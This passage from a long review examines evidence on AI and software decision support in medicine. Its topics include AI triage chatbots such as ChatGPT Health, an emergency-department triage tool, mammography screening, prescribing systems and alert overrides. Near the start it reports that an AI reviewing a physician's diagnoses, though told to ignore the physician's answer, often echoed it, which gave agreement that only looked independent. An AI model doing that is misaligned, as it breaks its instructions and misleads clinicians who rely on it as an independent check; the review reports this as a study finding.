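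The trial provides little evidence about over-reliance, because Everett and colleagues did not separately report how physicians responded to right and wrong advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The trial also does not show whether criticism works better than an answer, since the system always gave both.

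Everett and colleagues found a problem with asking an AI to review a doctor's reasoning. In small samples of cases from each group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them beforehand, but in only 3% when it had not. The AI was instructed to ignore the physician's answer while forming its own, but it did not always do so. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis might therefore receive agreement that looks independent. A remedy that is simple in principle would be for the software to produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and keep that answer hidden until the doctor has finished.

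Xu and colleagues also compared showing the AI's advice first with letting people judge first, and found no difference in final accuracy for either laypeople or physicians. However, seeing the AI first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points among physicians who received written explanations. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the clinician go first, which is hard to reconcile with the equal accuracy. In the mammography experiment, readers who formed their own view first still changed a correct reading to match the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases, only slightly below the 36.1% of cases in which readers followed it when it came first.

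Committing to an answer may make people harder to influence in either direction. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. If so, answering first would protect doctors from some wrong advice but also lose them some of the benefit of right advice, which is closer to doubting all advice than to telling right from wrong. Answering first still gives the hospital a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the tool's advice.

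Answering before the AI also takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first and followed the instructions spent an average of 723 seconds on each case, compared with 631 seconds when the AI went first. The extra 92 seconds would add up to 46 minutes for a doctor who saw 30 such patients in a day.

### Forced checks and selective display

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make users stop and think before they can accept advice, for example by hiding it for a time or having users explain why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, especially among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thought. *An Experimental Comparison of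 Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. On a busy ward, staff who have to type a reason for accepting every recommendation may soon paste in the same sentence each time, and the check would then take time without prompting any thought.

A hospital can save some of that time by showing fewer explanations. Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate a system that gives explanations only when the AI's confidence is in its top 15%. This system achieved 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% for a system that always explains. Limiting explanations in this way improves discrimination only if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, and an AI that is wrong but highly confident would still give persuasive explanations for its mistakes.

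Hiding the advice itself carries a greater risk, because users may take the absence of advice as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. Cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none, although cases with many marks may also be harder. Hiding the less certain marks could save some of those nine seconds, but it would leave more cancers unmarked, which the radiologists were more likely to miss.

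## Triage tools tested on written cases and in working services

Clinicians who use decision support can overrule it. But when someone at home asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, no clinician sees the answer, so only the patient can catch a mistake. Researchers have tested such tools mainly on written cases. For tools that nurses and radiologists use, there is also some evidence from working services.

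### Emergencies put to ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In the first days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency using published guidelines.

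Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's opinion or an obstacle such as poor insurance. That produced 960 answers. The results below are for the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
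| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error, but they differed in seriousness. It told most of the over-triaged patients with minor problems to book an appointment, which was one level too high, and told none to go to an emergency department. The under-triaged emergencies were patients with severe asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), whom it told to see a doctor within a day or two.

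In minor illness, test results cut over-triage of the patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. A negative throat swab, for example, made a bacterial infection unlikely. But test results could also lead the tool to underestimate urgency. In a supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it under-triaged the patient with ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers when it had the blood results and in none of 16 when it had only the symptoms. Some explanations described the patient's normal potassium as reassuring, although the other results met the definition of ketoacidosis. Similarly, for a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone and in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests.

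In cases with two acceptable triage levels, the tool departed from its usual answer 13% of the time when the message included a friend's or relative's opinion and 3% when it did not. Nearly all of the changed answers were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

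The 52% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two scenarios (each in two versions with 16 variants). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. Testing 16 variants of one case reveals much less about emergencies in general than testing 16 different cases would. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the tool got all 128 answers right. Including these answers would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many emergencies the tool misses among its users, since that depends on which emergencies people ask it about.

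The asthma and ketoacidosis cases are still worrying. Many families would call an ambulance for a stroke without asking a chatbot, so people probably need its advice more when an illness worsens gradually and nobody is sure how serious it is.

### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The study's prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, choose one of four letters and give its confidence as a percentage. ChatGPT Health had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

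Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions matter. In a first study, they gave five models an asthma case of their own, and each model answered 25 times with a letter and 25 times in free text. Three models sent the patient to the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 answers when choosing a letter, but in all 25 free-text answers. The other two, both Claude models, correctly did so every time in both formats.

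In a second study, the researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original cases. A language model rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the results. Two other language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
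|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84% | 21% |

Format made little difference to overall accuracy but a large difference to the figure for emergencies. The effect was also the reverse of that in the first study, with the models now scoring worse on free text. In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued that format rather than capability caused the failures. They withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance.

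All the under-triaged free-text answers for the emergencies received the letter for "within 24–48 hours", although they typically advised being seen the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so advice that could be sound counted as under-triage. For ketoacidosis without test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. This works only if the patient does the check, which the study could not test because it had no patients.

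The dispute differs between ketoacidosis and asthma. All six models sent both ketoacidosis cases to the emergency department every time they had to choose a letter. The asthma case without test results ranked low in every format, but the physician who audited the answers doubted that it was necessarily an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

In the asthma case with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which during an asthma attack can mean that breathing is starting to fail. With the original instructions, the six models identified the emergency in all 12 answers, while ChatGPT Health had identified it in only 3 of 16. The comparison is loose because the six models were tested on only one of the 16 variants, but ChatGPT Health got that variant wrong too. Because the instructions were identical, format cannot explain the difference.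 Model size might, since Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health themselves, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Each format produced new answers, so they could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. Their two automatic judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases.

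Newer models still under-triage some written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found under-triage rates of 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, based on only 50 answers per model.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

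In a conversation, a model can ask for missing facts, but the user can also leave things out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

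The chatbot users chose the right response no more often than the control group. About 43% of all choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

Participants using the models identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of answers. In conversation with participants, they did so in about 69% of cases, and participants included a relevant condition in their own answers less than 35% of the time. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the models gave their suggestions, and by at least 34 more between the suggestions and the final answers.

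Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions on users' final lists. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

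This is a reason to doubt that conversation will correct the errors seen in single-message tests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted replies to the model's questions. Such tests would check whether a model asks the right questions, but probably not whether people answer fully or act on what they read. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients chose the right response 57% of the time, and their results were a poor predictor of real people's results.

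The experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are much stronger and may ask better questions. The participants also had no symptoms and were reading about them for a small payment. A frightened person with a real headache might describe it more fully or less coherently than they did.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency without a tool

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. The Emergency Severity Index is the five-level scale that most American departments use, with level 1 the most urgent. The researchers compared the level each nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. For example, a level 3 patient who needed life-saving treatment counted as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two kinds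 of test or treatment counted as over-triaged.

By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. The 3.3% looks small beside the 52% for ChatGPT Health partly because it is a share of all patients, most of whom had no emergency to miss. Nurses failed to recognise 34% of critically ill patients and ranked half of patients with minor needs too high. The comparison with the chatbot is still rough, because the nurses were judged on what happened later, whereas the physicians who graded ChatGPT Health had the same written information as the tool. A nurse who hurries a patient with worrying chest pain may have been right even if the tests are normal.

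Nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and over-triaged 34.6%, compared with 3.1% and 26.0% of white patients. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

The errors included about 24,000 visits in which a patient at level 3 turned out to need one of a list of critical drugs. In half of those visits, the drug was concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who needed glucose were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. A rule to measure blood glucose at the triage desk for everyone taking such drugs might find many of these patients without machine learning.

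Nurses also placed 61% of all patients at level 3, which does little to separate those who can wait from those who cannot. Triage software makers often promise to distribute patients more usefully across the levels.

### An AI tool in three emergency departments

The largest study of such a tool in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which Andrew Taylor and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They analyzed 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system, comparing the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after.

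*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) explains how the software works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the chance of three outcomes: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital. If the chance of either of the first two is high, it suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it suggests level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission to hospital. The nurse sees the suggestion with a short explanation and chooses the final level.

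Levin and colleagues give the numbers for the middle and low levels, and subtraction supplies the rest.

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency (1–2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Middle (3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low urgency (4–5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

If nurses had kept assigning levels in the old proportions, about 10,500 fewer patients would have been given low-urgency levels in the second period. A change in who came to the departments could explain part of that shift. But even if all 7,840 extra visits were for minor problems, they would not account for about 4,500 of the additional low-urgency patients.

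Departments see low-ranked patients later and often send them to a fast-track area, where staff treat people quickly and some patients never get a bed. That suits a sprained ankle, but someone with a missed heart attack would be in the part of the department least prepared to treat it. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, younger patients tended to move down in the ranking and older ones up, and chest pain became more common at the low levels. Any new under-triage would therefore probably affect younger people with chest pain.

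The study found that nurses using the tool identified a larger share of the patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care, even though they ranked a smaller share of all patients as highly urgent. Changing the threshold for high urgency could not have done both, so unless the patients had changed, the nurses distinguished these patients better with the tool than they had without it. The news report also says that high-urgency patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Reordering the waiting room is unlikely to save that much time by itself, so some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as more free beds in intensive care.

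The median stay for all patients also fell, from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool, and they argue that the shorter stays made room for the extra visits. But the departments adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing how many patients came and why. A before-and-after study without comparison hospitals cannot fully separate those changes from the effect of the tool.

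Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed it, while those who seldom agreed always did worse than it. A nurse who agreed every time would do exactly as well as the tool, so the nurses who outperformed it must have gained their advantage by overruling it in some cases. Taylor and colleagues recognised that these may simply have been better nurses, who could tell when the tool was right. Pressing the others to agree would raise their results to the tool's level at best, and the hospital would lose any correct overrides they had been making.

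The researchers have financial interests in the results. Johns Hopkins University, where the tool originated, has licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the medical technology company Danaher. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for another Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties. Hinson also co-wrote the *NEJM AI* study, and Taylor reports research funding from a third subsidiary. Danaher paid for the economic analysis by Levin and colleagues, who estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed and by $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. Nearly all the extra revenue came from treating more people, so a hospital could profit from faster triage even if accuracy did not improve.

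The study did not establish whether patients did better after leaving the department. Its results would not show whether someone sent home from the fast track died a week later or went to another hospital. In both periods, about 2% of patients left before staff decided what to do with them. Independent evidence is scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies published between 2020 and 2025, the smallest with 146 patients.

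### Nurses and a model predicting admissions

In the three departments, nurses saw the tool's suggestion before choosing a triage level, so nobody knows what they would have chosen without it. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) kept the nurses' predictions separate from the model's. At six New York hospitals, 574 triage nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and the researchers compared their predictions with the model's for 46,912 visits.

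The published percentages imply the following errors per 1,000 patients, of whom about 196 were admitted.

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions not predicted | 69 | 57 |
| Admissions predicted wrongly | 115 | 89 |

The model made fewer errors of both kinds. When the researchers combined the two predictions, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone at the same threshold.

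The model's inputs already included the nurse's written notes and the urgency level the nurse had assigned, which was one of its strongest single predictors. The result therefore does not show that nurses had nothing to add. The method of combining the nurse's and the model's predictions was also crude, because it predicted an admission only when more than half of the votes favoured one. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could cancel the model's correct predictions of admission but could not add one it had missed. A better test would identify the patients the nurses got right and the model got wrong, and check whether they had anything in common.

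Admission is also a poor measure of urgency. Someone with anaphylaxis needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day, while a frail patient with a minor infection may need a bed but not for several hours. The predictions could help a hospital prepare beds earlier, but a wrong prediction would hold an empty bed for a patient who goes home or lengthen the wait in the department for one who stays. Nover and colleagues did not test the model in live use, so they could not measure either outcome.

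### Triage by telephone

Software was supporting telephone triage long before chatbots existed. In the ESTEEM trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2014, researchers randomised 42 English general practices, where almost 21,000 patients had asked to see a doctor the same day. In some practices a GP phoned the patient back, in others a nurse did so using decision-support software, and the rest carried on as usual.

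Telephone triage reduced the number of patients who saw a GP that day but increased contacts with the practice over the next 28 days, from 1.9 per patient under usual care to 2.7 after a call from a GP and 2.8 after a call from a nurse using software. The cost per patient was about the same in all three groups. Triage mostly changed who did the work and when, which a practice counting only same-day appointments would have mistaken for a reduction in work. Very few patients died in the week after asking for an appointment, so the trial could not show whether any of the three approaches missed more emergencies.

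Call handlers without clinical training answer Britain's NHS 111 telephone line and read questions from software. A controlled study of its first four pilot sites, published in 2013, found that emergency ambulance incidents rose by about 3%. The increase may have included patients who needed an ambulance and would not otherwise have called one. If it was over-triage, the harm fell on other people waiting for ambulances, and auditing the calls would not reveal who they were.

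The online version of NHS 111 can refer uncertain cases to a nurse. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini in a small test on written cases. The NHS tool sent four of five emergencies to an emergency department and told the fifth patient, who had a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure, to speak to an NHS 111 nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies but overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection. The test did not cover how soon the nurse would call or what the nurse would decide, so it cannot show whether the NHS tool's answer in the fifth case was a miss.

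### Mammograms and urgent scans

Breast screening offers better evidence about people whom a tool ranks low, because researchers can count interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The earlier screening missed some of these cancers.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

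In results published in 2025, radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The share of women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% with the software and 1.4% without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about a fifth.

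MASAI is therefore the strongest evidence so far that a triage tool can remove errors without adding as many elsewhere. Women with low scores are the most likely to be harmed by the change, because their mammograms have one reader instead of two. The total for interval cancers includes these women, but it could hide a small increase among them if there was a larger decrease among women with high scores. Some of the additional cancers found might never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Counting deaths would help settle that, but it will take many more years.

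Trials of triage tools for urgent scans have mostly measured how much sooner treatment starts for patients who have the target condition. A randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area, published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023, tested software that sent alerts to doctors' phones when it detected a blocked large artery in the brain. With the software, doctors began the procedure to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner. By design, the analysis covered only patients who had the blockage and underwent the procedure, 243 in all. It left out people with other urgent conditions whose scans or treatment might have waited while staff responded to an alert. The queueing model predicted longer delays for this group.

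### The errors each study could count

Only some of these studies could compare a tool with what would have happened without it.

| Study | Errors removed | Errors added | Who bears them | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Unknown, as there was no comparison group | Unknown; the tool missed 33 of 64 emergencies and over-triaged 83 of 128 minor cases | People whose illness is getting worse; clinics that see minor cases | What users would do with the advice |
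| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown; under-triage of 17% to 50% on the same emergencies | Patients who cannot do the checks a model suggests | Later messages; ChatGPT Health itself |
| Bean and colleagues | None found | Fewer relevant conditions named | People who leave out symptoms | Real illness; current models |
| Sax and colleagues | None, as no tool was in use | None; nurses mistriaged 32% of patients | Black patients more often than white | Whether better triage was possible with what nurses knew |
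| Taylor and colleagues | Some missed critical illness | Unknown among patients moved down | Probably younger people with chest pain | Outcomes after discharge |
| Nover and colleagues | 12 missed and 26 false predictions per 1,000 | None overall | Patients waiting for a bed | Effects in live use |
| ESTEEM | Some same-day appointments avoided | More contacts later | Patients who must call again; practice staff | Rare missed emergencies |
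| MASAI | Missed cancers | Slightly more false alarms | Women with one reader instead of two | Deaths; overtreatment |
| Houston stroke trial | 11 minutes of delay | Unknown | Possibly patients with other urgent conditions | Delays to everyone else |

A hospital could fill the largest gap in the evidence on emergency triage at moderate cost. Nurses would record their own triage level before seeing the software's suggestion, so the hospital could identify patients whom the software then moved to a less urgent level. Staff would follow a random sample of those patients for 30 days and record any visits to other hospitals.

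The sample has to be fairly large. If none of *n* patients suffers a serious miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With no misses among 300 patients, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 105 people among the roughly 10,500 additional low rankings in the three departments. With none among 3,000 patients, the limit would fall to 0.1%, or about 10 people. The hospital would also need to follow patients whom the software moved up, since the nurses would otherwise have missed some of them.

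## Observation of prescribing systems, alerts and clinicians' skills in practice

Hospitals installed prescribing software long before they had AI triage tools, so researchers have had years to study its effects. The basic system is computerised physician order entry (CPOE), in which doctors order drugs and tests on a screen instead of on paper. Many versions also suggest doses or give alerts.

### Errors that the software made easier

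In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues described 22 ways in which one such system made errors more likely. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed American teaching hospital, then surveyed 261 junior doctors.

Some of the risks came from missing or misleading information. The screen listed drugs in the units that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10, and some doctors took this for the smallest effective dose. In the previous three months, 73% of doctors had relied on the screen to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, although the list wasn't designed as advice. Approval for antibiotics ran out after three days, and the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors working on the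 screen did not see. Most doctors (83%) had noticed an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics.

Other risks came from a poor fit with hospital routine. Changing a dose took two steps, so if a doctor entered the new order and forgot to cancel the old one, the patient could receive both. An intern who ordered a morning test for "tomorrow" after midnight delayed it by a day. Allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacist.

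According to the abstract, three-quarters of the doctors observed each of these risks, and the risks occurred at least weekly. In the published survey results, however, only 22% to 55% of doctors, depending on the problem, encountered it at least a few times a week. Koppel and colleagues studied one hospital with an old system, measured opportunities for error rather than injuries, and did not compare the system with paper orders. Pharmacists there reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. Still, the team had not expected the software to contribute to errors, and discovered the problem only because the interviews were open-ended.

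### Child deaths after installation

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital from other hospitals. The hospital introduced computerized physician order entry (CPOE) hospital-wide within six days. In the 13 months before, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high with CPOE as before it.

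In 2010, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported the opposite result from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, which had introduced CPOE in 2007. Deaths among all its inpatients fell from 1.01 to 0.72 per 100 discharges. The adjusted decrease was 20%. Both hospitals had bought their software from Cerner.

The way each hospital introduced the software may explain much of the difference. In the interview *CPOE and Patient Safety* (Healthcare Innovation, 2013), Longhurst said that doctors in Pittsburgh had written orders before a transferred child arrived, but the new system made them wait until the child was in the building. In the first hour, a second doctor often had to sit at the computer instead of helping at the bedside. At Stanford, urgent drugs, scans and test results arrived sooner after the order than they had on paper. Harm from drugs did not change significantly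 there, so Longhurst suspects that faster treatment saved lives. If he is right, the effect on deaths in both hospitals had little to do with the prescribing errors that CPOE was meant to prevent.

Seattle's children's hospital, another Cerner customer, learned from Pittsburgh's experience. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, it prepared standard order sets, kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in emergencies, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Deaths in its intensive care unit did not change over the next 13 months.

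However, the Pittsburgh and Stanford studies counted different patients. Han and colleagues looked only at transferred children, many of whom needed immediate treatment. A similar rise in deaths in so small a group could have gone unnoticed among Stanford's 17,432 discharges. The five months in Pittsburgh also could not cover every season, and Longhurst said that all the extra deaths there came in the first three months. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* notes that deaths at Stanford had already fallen after the hospital created rapid response teams in 2005. The confidence interval for Stanford's later 20% fall runs from less than 1% to 40%. Neither study reliably estimates CPOE's effect on mortality, but the delayed orders are a plausible cause of the extra deaths, and a hospital could check its own records for such delays.

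### Four years of electronic prescribing

A trial in Sydney, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022), supports the idea that the first weeks are the most dangerous. The researchers randomised the order in which eight groups of wards at a children's hospital moved from paper to electronic prescribing. For a time, some wards used paper while others used the new system, so other changes at the hospital are less likely to explain the results.

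In the first 70 days, the total rate of prescribing errors hardly changed, but errors serious enough that a child could have needed treatment rose by 62%. Errors that actually caused harm were rare, at about 1.5 per 1,000 orders under either system. A year later, the total error rate was 36% lower than on paper, but the rate of potentially harmful errors was about the same. No ward was using paper by then, so the one-year result is a simple before-and-after comparison.

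*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) followed the same hospital for four years. Pharmacists judged whether the software's design had contributed to each potentially harmful error, and could reproduce errors in a test copy of the system. In one kind of error, a doctor changed an intravenous drug to an oral one but left in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

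| Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | First 70 days | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software contributed | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other errors | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The software's share of these errors rose from 31% to 43% because other errors fell by more than half. Raban and colleagues found no significant difference in software-related errors between the first weeks and the fourth year, so practice alone had not removed them. After five years, the system had safeguards against only a third of the software-related errors they had found.

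These gains do not always occur elsewhere. In four South African hospital facilities, *Hybrid electronic record* found errors in the drug's strength in 18% of electronic prescriptions and 1% of handwritten ones.

### When overriding an alert is sensible

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. That share depends partly on the type of alert and partly on how researchers chose and judged the overrides. For drug interaction alerts, it was 0% in one 2016 study of intensive care and 82% in another.

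Even a reliable figure for the share of overrides that were appropriate can hide a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, two wards each receive 100 alerts, 10 of which call for a change of treatment, and doctors on each ward override 90. Doctors on the first ward act on all 10 important alerts, while those on the second act on five of them and on five useless ones. Reviewers who looked only at the overrides would judge 100% of them appropriate on the first ward and 94% on the second, although the second ward missed half of the important alerts. A hospital therefore needs to know what share of the important alerts its staff acted on.

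Some evidence suggests that a minority of overrides account for most of the danger. A summary by CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, describes a 2018 study in intensive care. About four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. At those rates, a fifth of the overrides would account for about 60% of the harm. (Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may also judge the override more severely.)

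A sound override and a lapse can look identical in the computer's log. One doctor reads an allergy warning, remembers that the patient has taken the drug safely for years and closes it. Another closes it unread, is right only because most such warnings are false, and will eventually close a true one too. The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts help only a little in telling the two apart. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, most often because they intended to repeat the measurement, which is good practice if they then did so. Other alerts are designed in a way that makes them appear at the wrong moment, so closing them is the only reasonable response.

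*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted it in 63% of 2,361 cases, and that share stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing alert fatigue. Nearly all the overrides (845 of 882) were for patients who had taken this kind of drug before. Prescribers accepted 96% of the warnings for other patients. Prescribers seem to have been reading the warnings, though earlier tolerance does not guarantee that a higher dose or a longer course is safe.

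### Fewer alerts and harder stops

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by removing those that rarely stop a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results for three levels of alert in one hospital's software. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Removing the reminders would have cut the total number of alerts by 42% and let through 517 of the about 41,000 prescriptions that were stopped, but these counts don't show how dangerous those 517 were.

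Making alerts harder to override can delay treatment that patients need. In a trial reported by University of Pennsylvania researchers in 2010, a near-absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic changed many more orders than the usual warning did. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

The best evidence for reducing the number of alerts comes from a trial published in 2024, in which nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment, patients received 12% fewer of those combinations following the switch. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing alerts about lower-risk combinations in those units with the effect of introducing high-risk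 alerts in the other four. The 12% also measures drug combinations rather than injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight eligible controlled studies of interaction alerts up to the end of 2024, and describes their effect on patients as unproven.

### Sepsis and deterioration warnings

Sepsis warnings can also give staff too many false alarms, but the cases they miss are more dangerous. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of health records, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sánchez gives the model's area under the curve as 0.63, which means it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18%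 of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one flag in eight was correct.

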